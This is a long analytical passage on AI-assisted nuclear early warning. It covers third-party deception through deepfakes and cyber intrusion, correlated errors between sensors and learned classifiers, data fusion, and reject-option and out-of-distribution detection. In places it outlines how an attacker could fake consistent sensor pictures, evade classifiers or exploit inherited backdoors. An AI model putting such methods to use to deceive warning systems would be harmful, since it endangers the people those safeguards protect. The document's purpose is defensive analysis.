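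No third party has ever provoked a nuclear war between other states, and many people thought the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that it is becoming more plausible, because a group that wants a nuclear catastrophe might find it easier to provoke one than to acquire a bomb. He says AI lowers the skill needed for cyberattacks and makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce. Attackers are also hard to identify in cyberspace, so one attacker could strike two rival states and lead each to blame the other.

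He sketches three scenarios:

- A group without a state attacks the computers of two nuclear rivals, and each concludes that the other is about to strike.
- During a crisis, a third party floods the internet with fake satellite images and other data that show one side's mobile missile launchers on the move. The other side strikes first.
- A state hires hackers to feed a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system a fake video of foreign commanders planning a surprise attack.

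Johnson classifies the second scenario as an attack on early warning, but it doesn't require a warning satellite or radar to report anything. The false evidence reaches the leaders through intelligence and the media. In the launch rule, this evidence raises the prior odds of an attack instead of the likelihood ratio of an alarm.

That could still be dangerous, because an ordinary false alarm might then be enough for the rule to recommend a launch. The third party would not have to fake a missile, but it would need a false alarm to happen by chance at the right time.

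In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Dumbacher worries that a deepfake (a realistic but false video, image or recording) could convince a leader that a first strike was under way. She also suggests that an AI-supported intelligence platform could wrongly report that an adversary was mobilising or had attacked with a dirty bomb. She concludes that people must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent such errors.

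Her examples show that deepfakes spread, but not that they change governments' decisions. One in 2022 showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, but they kept fighting. Another, in 2023, persuaded some people that President Putin had declared a full mobilisation. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, observe that nearly any party to a conflict can now make deepfakes of its opponent's leaders. Governments know this, and may become slower to believe genuine recordings.

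Johnson cites a 2016 case in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, apparently without checking the story, responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was also a nuclear power. The false report led only to a tweet, and the Israeli defence ministry then exposed the story as false.

### What would have to succeed at once

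Suppose a third party tries to fake a missile attack through the warning system. To start a war, several things have to go right:

1. The satellite data have to show launches from a believable place.
2. Radars have to show the same missiles minutes later, on matching paths.
3. The picture has to stay consistent while officers compare it with raw data and with other command posts.
4. The leader has to order a launch before the missiles are due to land.
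5. Nobody must discover the intrusion in the meantime.

If each of the five conditions had a one in ten chance and they were unrelated, an attempt would succeed one time in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that the conditions are unrelated is weak. An intruder who controlled the software that combines the sensor data might meet the first three conditions together, which would raise the chance to one in 1,000. If a machine also made the launch decision, the fourth condition would no longer depend on a person's doubts, and the chance could approach one in 100.

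The 1979 and 1980 alarms both failed the third condition. A deliberate attacker would try to keep the picture consistent, but would have to know every independent way officers can check it. The fictional sergeant in the article by Falcone and colleagues cannot make this check because a new machine-learning system has made the raw data inaccessible to him. If real modernisation also cut officers off from the raw data, it would help an attacker more than any weakness in the classifier.

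A state that provoked a nuclear war between larger powers in the hope of profiting could itself suffer fallout, collapsing trade and food shortages, and would face retaliation if the survivors traced the attack to it. Nearly every government would therefore have more to lose than to gain from a catalytic war. These risks would deter a group that wants mass destruction for its own sake much less, although such a group is less likely to have the skill for a simultaneous deception. An Arms Control Association review of Johnson's later book names both states without nuclear weapons and non-state groups as possible catalysts. Falcone and colleagues mention the more modest aim of making the United States look reckless, which would require a visible alarm but not a war.

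A president who receives a false warning may notice that the political situation does not fit an attack, or may hesitate. An automated system would retaliate under conditions fixed in advance, so an attacker who learned them would know exactly what to fake. Lowther and McGiffin propose telling the adversary that automatic mode is on, which would also tell any third party when to fake an attack.

### Defences and their limits

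An authentication code protects data sent between computers. The sender calculates the code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with the same key. This stops most forgers, because they don't have the key. The check that NORAD added after the faulty chip of 1980 detects accidental errors but not forgeries, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the right number for a false message.

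Authentication proves only where a message came from. The simulated raid of 1979 would probably have carried valid codes, since NORAD's own computers sent it to the screens. Codes also don't help if the sensor has detected a decoy, malware is already running on the sender's computer, or someone has stolen the key.

Keeping a classifier secret makes crafted inputs harder to design, but it is a partial defence at best because attacks often transfer from one model to another. Engineers can instead check inputs for signs of tampering. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* found that existing defences failed against its attack, then proposed a new one that scored up to 99% on F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of warnings that are correct. The new defence was built for one known attack, and an attacker could exploit any check that rejects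 suspicious inputs to get genuine ones rejected. For training data, engineers can keep signed records of where each example came from, though these cannot show that a trusted supplier was honest.

Using different kinds of sensors forces an attacker to deceive several physical measurements at once, provided that the sensors' data do not pass through the same computer. People can also check an alarm, but Tamburrini notes that this may use up the time that AI was supposed to save.

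Hotlines let the accused side deny that it has attacked. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants nuclear powers to strengthen crisis communication channels for problems with AI. In a catalytic war the denial would be true, but a real attacker would also deny it, so the denial is almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to one). Hotlines are more useful before an alarm, when a state can report an intrusion or announce a rocket launch. They also need their own authentication, because software can now imitate a leader's voice.

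Deepfakes require a different kind of protection. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Wilde (2025) puts more hope in stronger institutions than in digital tools for verifying recordings. Nuclear commands can already check a video of an attack against sensors that should have detected it. A fake of an enemy's secret plans is harder to check, because sensors wouldn't be expected to detect anything.

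Delaying any retaliation until weapons have landed keeps fake missiles from triggering it, however they are faked, because they never land. But a state that expects to lose its forces in the first explosions may not want to wait.

### Teaching operators to ignore an alarm

An adversary can also use false alarms to prepare for a real attack. In their War on the Rocks article on surprise attack, Nuño and Standley warn that operators will be reluctant to declare an emergency if they have been "burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy." This requires far less than provoking a catalytic war, because operators can recognize each alarm as false after a minute or two and no leader has to believe any of them.

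On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates on Hawaii saw more than 50 aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away. They checked their equipment, found no fault and reported what they had seen. Headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers, and minutes later the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor. The officers accepted a harmless explanation they already had, although nobody had caused earlier false alarms there on purpose. Repeated false alarms would give officers similar explanations for dismissing a real warning.

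Operators would have good reason to lose faith in the system and hesitate. In the earlier crisis example, one harmless event in 10,000 set off the system, and an alarm raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 99%. If an adversary could provoke alarms until one harmless event in 100 set it off, an alarm would raise the chance to only about 50%.

Learned classifiers could make this worse. After a series of unexplained alarms, engineers would probably label the events harmless and retrain the classifier on them. If the adversary had modelled its decoys on its own missiles, the retrained classifier would give a real attack a low score before any operator had the chance to doubt the warning.

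## When separate sensors make the same mistake

Dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack, is the main protection against an error in one sensor. It protects less well when the two sensors' errors are correlated, and learned classifiers can create new correlations between them.

### What a small correlation does

Call a sensor and the software that interprets it a channel. Suppose each of two channels raises a false alarm for a harmless event with probability p. If their errors are unrelated, both err with probability p². Their correlation, ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both channels always err on the same events. In general,

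chance that both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The table shows the result when each channel raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000.

| Correlation | Chance that both channels err |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If each of two channels has a false alarm probability p of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes a double false alarm about 100 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. When one channel raises a false alarm, the other raises one too about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. To keep most of the benefit of a second channel, the correlation has to be about as small as p.

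Adding more channels does not prevent false alarms that share a cause across all of them. Suppose each channel gives a false alarm on one event in 1,000, and 10% of those false alarms have a cause that affects every channel. All the channels then give a false alarm together on one event in 10,000, however many there are. If their errors were unrelated, three channels would do so on one event in a billion.

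A launch rule that wrongly treats two sensor channels as independent can start a war. Suppose each channel detects every attack and raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 10,000, and the chance of an attack beforehand is one in a million. If both channels raise an alarm, a machine that multiplies their likelihood ratios gets a combined ratio of 100 million, calculates a 99% chance of attack, and launches. If the channels' false alarms have a correlation of 0.1, the combined ratio is only about 100,000 and the chance of attack is about 9%.

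Errors can be correlated even if neither channel influences the other, because some events are harder to classify than others. Suppose one harmless event in 1,000 is difficult, and each channel mistakes half of these for attacks. On all other harmless events, each channel errs once in 2,000. Each channel's overall false-alarm rate is then about one in 1,000. Even if the channels err independently on any given event, both will err on about one harmless event in 4,000.

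Using two sensors that work on different physical principles helps because an event that is difficult for one, such as sunlight on clouds for an infrared satellite, is often easy for the other. It does not help with a real rocket on a harmless flight, because both sensors will correctly detect the rocket.

Requiring two channels to confirm an attack also increases missed attacks, because either channel can block a correct alarm. If each independently misses 1% of attacks, the pair misses nearly 2%.

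### What two channels can share

In the threshold era, channels mostly shared computers and communication lines, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in that shared equipment. Self-driving cars have similar problems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines its sensors. Calibration faults can shift the positions that sensors report, while each sensor still appears to work normally. Warning software that matches satellite detections to radar tracks could fail in the same way if a shared clock or coordinate system were faulty.

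Sensors that work on different physical principles can still make the same mistake. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar software can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background, so both may miss it. The paper concludes that using different kinds of sensor can reduce shared weaknesses but not eliminate them.

Learned classifiers add three sources of correlation:

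- *Shared training data or simulators.* If one simulator produces both the infrared and the radar data for an imagined raid, both classifiers learn its mistakes about the enemy. Wrong labels can also reach both. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of cases where many decision-makers use similar algorithms, found that sharing training data reliably made their outcomes more alike.
- *A shared supplier or base model.* Engineers often adapt a large pretrained model instead of starting afresh. Two classifiers built from the same one may inherit its weaknesses, including any backdoor, and an attack designed for one may work on the other. *Picking on the Same Person* found mixed results for shared base models, depending on how engineers adapted them.
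- *Data fusion.* One model can combine the readings of every sensor before anyone sees separate verdicts. There are then no longer two channels to compare.

A more accurate classifier can therefore make a warning system worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. A similar effect can occur with two sensors. Two old detectors with independent errors and false-alarm rates of one in 1,000 would both raise a false alarm on one event in a million. Two learned classifiers with false-alarm rates of one in 10,000 and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors would both do so on one event in 100,000, which is ten times as often, even though each classifier alone raises a tenth as many false alarms as an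 old detector.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software long before learned classifiers. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption on a problem close to missile warning. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that examined simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases.

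The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented these faults.

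The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded that voting could still improve reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programs that write software, using the same specification and varying the AI model, the tool that ran it and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these 48 programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Programs failed on the same cases even when they came from different companies'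 models or were written in different programming languages. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped, because it removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, though not mistakes that most of the group shared. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but about a third of the groups failed at least once.

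### Shared errors in machine learning models

Recent studies of machine learning find the same pattern. Most test language models, which learn from large collections of text, because models from many companies have answered the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. If this holds for missile classifiers, their errors may become more correlated as they improve.

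Buying from two suppliers may not provide two independent classifiers. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation of errors was 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. Together, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

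Retraining the same model does not add much variety either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two models that started from the same base and differed only in the random numbers used in later training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a wrong answer that several models shared. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved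 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs failed independently, and 24% when one model wrote all five.

The errors of the programs in that study overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. An attack with new weapons would be an edge case for a warning system, so error correlations measured on routine events may be lower than those during such an attack.

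Leaders also need an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, and asking several AI models for it may be little better than asking one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

These numbers do not transfer directly to missile warning. Most of the models received identical inputs, while a satellite and a radar measure different things, so classifiers using their data should share fewer errors. The models also made mistakes often, and a correlation between common errors does not show how often rare ones coincide. But even a correlation of 0.05, about a tenth of the figure between families in *Hidden Clones*, would make a double false alarm about 50 times as likely as it would be with independent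 errors, in the example with false-alarm rates of one in 1,000.

The evidence applies more directly to Lowther and McGiffin's safeguard for an American dead hand, which relies on agreement between algorithms of different design. Differently designed algorithms did not make independent errors in any of these studies.

### The case for fusion

Engineers fuse sensor data because fusion averages out noise, can keep working when one sensor fails, and can produce a verdict sooner. It can also use weak evidence that a strict rule requiring two confirmations would discard.

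*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of slides from the nuclear security organisation WINS, compares two ways of combining sensor data to detect a radioactive shipment. A system that experts design by hand reports a shipment only if video shows the object and a detector finds radiation. A learned system instead takes features from both sensors and finds more complicated relationships between them.

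To compare the two approaches in the brightness example, suppose infrared and radar readings both average 0 for noise and 4 for a missile, with a standard deviation of 1, and fluctuate independently. One rule raises an alarm if both readings exceed 2. The other raises an alarm if their sum exceeds 4.64, which gives the same false-alarm rate from noise. The last column shows the results when a reflection produces an infrared reading of 8 and the radar detects only noise.

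| Rule | Noise that raises an alarm | Missiles missed | Chance that the reflection raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings exceed 2 | 0.05% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| The total exceeds 4.64 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 99.96% |

Adding the readings cuts the number of missed missiles by four-fifths, because a strong radar reading can make up for a weak infrared one. But a very strong infrared reading can also make up for a radar that detects nothing, the error dual phenomenology should prevent. Adding the readings would perform better in tests with ordinary noise, and only a test with reflections would reveal the problem. A neural network could learn to treat such a mismatch as a likely false alarm, but only if its training data contained enough examples.

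Fusion also helps if an attack destroys the radars, because a fused system can continue with the satellites alone, while a rule that always requires both sensors can never confirm the attack. The designers would have to decide how much evidence to require from the satellites, and whether the system should also rely on them alone when the radars have merely broken down.

### China's research on fusion

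China is building both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require two independent confirmations. In the Jamestown Foundation's article on Chinese early warning, Alex Richter and Makena Tom, students at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that it probably does not. They think that research on fusion and the stress on speed both weaken dual phenomenology. Their evidence comes mainly from Chinese publications:

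- Researchers linked to the armed forces' Korla Missile Test Complex tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors.
- Papers from 2017 and 2018, by authors affiliated with the armed forces, use AI-assisted models to combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output.
- Chinese studies of false alarms, including two on infrared satellites from the Air Force Early Warning Academy, look for technical remedies instead of political safeguards.
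- The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a military textbook, calls for rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and says very little about false alarms.

Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom infer that China may prefer better software to a second, separate confirmation. They worry that operators under time pressure would rely on a single confident verdict based on merged sensor data. Merging the data may also make it harder to trace a detection to a particular sensor.

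They acknowledge that fusion does not prove that China lacks a dual phenomenology requirement, and that secrecy prevents a confident judgement. Three signs would point the other way:

- Fused results only advise or support operators, who check other sensors before reporting to leaders.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Chinese leaders or political writers discuss the danger of false alarms more often.

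They found few of these signs in Chinese military journals and public discussion. Exceptions include Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, who warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all major powers put their nuclear forces on higher alert.

The evidence supports Richter and Tom's concern better than their conclusion. Engineers who want to shoot down missiles also need to identify them quickly with several sensors, so the fusion papers may have little to do with nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom themselves think China's work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft is meant for air and missile defence. A state would also be unlikely to publish its rules for confirming a nuclear attack, so the lack of public discussion is weak evidence that no such rules exist. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research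 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warns that China's secrecy has led some American officials to make worst-case assumptions about other parts of its nuclear policy.

The United States is also bringing its warning data together. In Sodders, *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Space Force officers explain that separate systems used to hold much of the data, but FORGE, the new ground system, will process all of it centrally. They plan to add ground radar data later, so that operators can match a satellite detection to a radar track. This should improve tracking, but a single software fault could then affect both satellite and radar data. The article does not report whether the two will still be assessed separately. Separate assessment matters because, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, the American military uses dual phenomenology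 to set the threat level of a possible missile.

### Designs that keep both benefits

A warning system can fuse its data and still require separate confirmations. The simplest design gives each type of sensor its own classifier, training data, computer and communication line. Another program fuses the data to improve tracks, predict targets and show operators where to look. Its score can start an investigation, but it does not count as confirmation of an attack unless the separate classifiers also agree. This design would satisfy the first two of Richter and Tom's signs.

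Designers can also set a minimum for each sensor. In the example, they could require each reading to exceed 1, in addition to requiring the total to exceed 4.64. The system would then miss about 1.0% of missiles, barely more than with the total alone, while the chance that the reflection raises an alarm would fall from almost 100% to 16%. Averaging four radar readings with unrelated noise would cut that chance to 2.3%.

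A third design pairs the learned program with a simple one that engineers can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design for self-driving vehicles and similar machines, lets the simple program use some outputs of the learned software. The researchers prove that the design still protects against failures of the learned detector, provided that the outputs the simple program uses come from functions independent of that detector. In missile warning, a threshold detector that checked an infrared classifier could use a radar track, but not the classifier's estimate of where the missile is. The proof also assumes that the simple program never fails under the conditions for which engineers verified it, and those conditions can be hard to list, as the example of sunlight on clouds shows.

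Engineers have to measure how often the channels err together in any design, because different names and suppliers are a poor guide to whether their errors overlap. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different family of models shared no fewer errors with the original judge. The arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the original judge's gained the most, 10 percentage points, and the one whose errors overlapped most gained the least, 3 points. With only six arrangements, this is suggestive at best.

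Testing the two classifiers from the earlier example on a million archived harmless events would reveal a large correlation between their errors. If each has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, both should err on about one event if their errors are unrelated, and on about 100 if the correlation is 0.1. Engineers could then look for the shared cause and remove it, as Knight and Leveson recommend, instead of hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. But a low count of shared errors would be evidence only about the kinds of event in the archive. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

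Officers can provide another partly separate check, but only if they read the raw data and not just the fused verdict. *LAION-C* (2025) measured how much people's mistakes on unusual pictures overlapped with those of image-recognition programs, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. The scores were between 0.15 and 0.45, so people's mistakes differed considerably from the programs'.

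## Classifiers that decline to answer

A classifier normally has to give every input one of its known labels, however little the input resembles its training examples. Designers can add another output, abstention, which passes the case to another sensor or to a person. This could stop some confident mistakes before they reach a commander, but only if the classifier abstains on inputs it would otherwise mislabel and somebody has time to deal with them.

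### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the IBM researcher C. K. Chow showed that a program should decline to answer when the expected penalty for its best label exceeds the penalty for referring the case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a referral. The program should then choose a label only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

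The same rule works when one error is worse than the other. In the earlier launch rule, a false launch was treated as 99 times as bad as a missed retaliation. Suppose a missed retaliation has a loss of 1 and referring the decision to a person has a loss of 0.1.

| Probability of an attack | Expected cost of launching | Expected cost of not launching | Cost of referring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
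| 5% | 94 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Do not launch |
| 50% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Refer |
| 99.5% | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0.1 | Refer |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 0.9995 | 0.1 | Launch |

The machine refers every case in which the probability of an attack is between 10% and about 99.9%. Without this option, it would launch whenever that probability exceeded 99%, so being able to refer cases raises the odds of an attack required for launch from 99 to 1 to about 990 to 1.

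The assumed penalty of 0.1 for referring a case covers the delay and the chance that the person decides wrongly. It would not stay constant during an attack. If nobody could answer before the warheads landed, referring the case would amount to not launching, and the machine's launch threshold would return to 99%. A machine that followed Chow's rule would therefore need less evidence to launch as time ran out.

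The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and classifiers are often overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. With separate thresholds, a warning centre could refer a doubtful "not a missile" more readily than a doubtful "missile".

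### The risk-coverage curve

A classifier that abstains more often makes fewer mistakes on the cases it answers. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

The brightness detector from earlier sections shows the trade-off. Noise readings average 0, missile readings average 4, and the two are equally common. The detector refers readings near its threshold of 2 and answers the rest.

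| Readings it refers | Coverage | Mistakes among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 94% | 0.66% |
| 1 to 3 | 84% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | 69% | 0.03% |

Designers can choose a point on the curve by setting a penalty for each referral, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to refer the cases with the highest expected loss. This helps a warning centre, which can count its analysts more easily than it can estimate the value of their time. The classifier's scores do not have to be calibrated, as long as they rank the cases in the right order.

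The curve can mislead when missiles are rare. If one track in 1,200 is a missile, a program that labels every track "not a missile" has full coverage and is wrong only 0.08% of the time. Designers have to give a missed missile a much larger loss than a false alarm for the curve to be useful.

### Doubtful inputs and unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when an input lies where the classes overlap, like a brightness of 2. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too different from the training examples, perhaps because of a broken sensor, a deliberate deception or a new kind of event.

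Chow's rule refers ambiguous inputs but usually does not detect novel ones, because most classifiers learn only how to separate the classes and not which inputs are common. The classifier labeled the dim, long-burning fire described earlier a missile with 99.99% confidence, so Chow's rule would not refer it unless the penalty for a referral were close to zero.

A detector for out-of-distribution inputs is meant to fill this gap. It can use the classifier's own output, or it can work as a separate filter that checks each input first. Hendrickx and colleagues note that engineers can add a filter to an existing classifier without retraining it, and can tell whether the filter or the classifier rejected an input. But a filter that doesn't use the classifier's output can't account for where the classifier tends to be wrong.

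### Reading scores and measuring distances

One family of detectors reads the classifier's scores:

1. Run a set of familiar examples through the classifier and record its highest confidence for each.
2. Find the confidence that 95% of these examples exceed.
3. Run the new input through the classifier.
4. Refer the input if its highest confidence is below that level.

Some versions use the raw scores from before the softmax step. These would catch the exploding meteor from the earlier example, which had the same 98% confidence as a missile but much lower raw scores.

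The other family measures how far an input is from the training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each one.
2. Scale each list of numbers to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
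3. Measure the distance from each example to its nearest neighbour, or to its tenth or hundredth nearest.
4. Set a limit that nearly all of these distances fall below.
5. Process a new input in the same way, and refer it if its distance exceeds the limit.

A simpler version measures the distance to the average of the nearest class. The table shows both approaches applied to the classifier that uses brightness and duration, with each detector set to pass 95% of familiar events. To pass, an event needs a confidence of at least about 98.6% under the first detector, or a distance of at most about 2.45 standard deviations under the second.

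| Event with average readings | Confidence in "missile" | Detector that reads scores | Distance from nearest average | Detector that measures distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar missile | 99.9996% | Accepts | 0 | Accepts |
| New missile that burns fast | 99.3% | Accepts | 2.5 | Refers, just |
| Dim fire that burns for a long time | 99.99% | Accepts | 4.2 | Refers |
| Bright, very short flash | 97% | Refers | 3.0 | Refers |

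Distance works better here because both measurements matter and the detector uses both. In a neural network, the distance depends on which information the hidden layers keep. If a network had learned to ignore duration, the detector could not distinguish two events that differed only in duration.

### The burden on a warning centre

Researchers usually measure these detectors by the share of unfamiliar inputs they wrongly accept when they accept 95% of familiar ones. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) calls this the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. "Positive" here means "familiar", so this is not a false-alarm rate.

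A detector that rejected 5% of familiar tracks would refer about 325 of the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month, or 11 a day. It would also refer about three ordinary missile launches a year, assuming five launches a month. Passing 99% of familiar tracks would cut the total to about two referrals a day but let more unfamiliar tracks through.

Eleven referrals a day is manageable, but very few would involve a new kind of event. If one such track appeared each month and the detector caught half of them, analysts would find one in about 650 referrals.

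### Inputs that are very different or only slightly different

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) separates "far" unfamiliar inputs, whose content is very different, from "near" ones, which belong to new classes that resemble the familiar ones. Detectors usually do better on far inputs. *RankOOD* (2025) reports tests on a program trained on ten classes of small photographs. The basic method, which uses the program's confidence, wrongly accepted 48% of near inputs and 32% of far ones. A method that measures distance wrongly accepted 50% and 32%.

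Results also vary greatly between tests. In *TriScore* (2026), detectors had to spot images from classes left out of training. One detector that uses raw scores wrongly accepted 75% of the unfamiliar images in a test with photographs but 9% in a test with handwritten digits.

Rainey and colleagues, who work mainly for the US Navy and Air Force, tested the nearest-neighbour detector on radar images of military vehicles. They trained a network on simulated images with heavy random noise added, then tested it on other images, including real ones. A missile classifier would similarly have to go from simulated attacks to a real one. The researchers set the detector's limit to pass about 99% of familiar images. The ranges cover four copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights.

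| Test images | Share the detector would refer | Share the network classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise as in training | 1% to 2% | 94% to 96% |
| Simulated, without added noise | 48% to 92% | 91% to 99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16% to 32% | 69% to 87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82% to 96% | 26% to 81% |
| Photographs of objects, and random noise | 100% | Not applicable |

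The detector was perfect on photographs and noise, which are easy to tell from a radar image of a tank. It referred many of the clean simulated images that the network could classify, and let through more than two-thirds of the real ones, on which the network made many more mistakes. The most accurate copy of the network misclassified 172 of the real images, or 13%. The detector referred 32% of the real images but let through 76 of the misclassified ones, which left an error rate of 8% on the images it didn't refer.

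Retraining the same network from a different random start raised the detector's referral rate on clean simulated images from 48% to 92%. Underspecification therefore affects which inputs a system refers as well as how it labels them. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is not a good substitute for measuring whether a network can still do its job. Their steep-angle test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, but they report that another method based on the same hidden layer led to a similar conclusion.

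Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) write in *RS-OOD* that existing detectors are poorly suited to satellite and aerial images because data are scarce, scenes are complicated and conditions vary greatly. They report better results from a model that links images to text. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates detectors on speed as well as accuracy. Speed would matter in missile warning because a late referral is useless.

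A new missile would probably be a near input because it would still be a hot object climbing on a column of exhaust. A detector would therefore be more likely to miss it than to miss a forest fire or a failing sensor.

### Why nobody can guarantee detection

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method trained only on familiar inputs could be sure of detecting unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if, as training examples accumulate, the method's expected loss approaches the lowest that its family of rules can achieve. This has to hold for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration. They proved that no method can achieve this if the unfamiliar inputs can be anything at all. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

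1. Every rule can make two errors, referring a familiar input or accepting an unfamiliar one.
2. Detection is learnable only if the family contains rules that come as close as possible to avoiding both errors at once.
3. If reducing one error increases the other, the best compromise depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are and what they look like.
4. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so no method can work out that compromise from them.

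Such a compromise can be unavoidable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In the two-input example, some readings from the fast-burning missile are identical to readings from ordinary missiles, so a classifier with a stricter limit would refer more readings from both.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital sensor has a finite number of possible readings, but the guarantee applies only as the number of examples grows without limit, and no archive could cover more than a tiny fraction of all possible infrared images.

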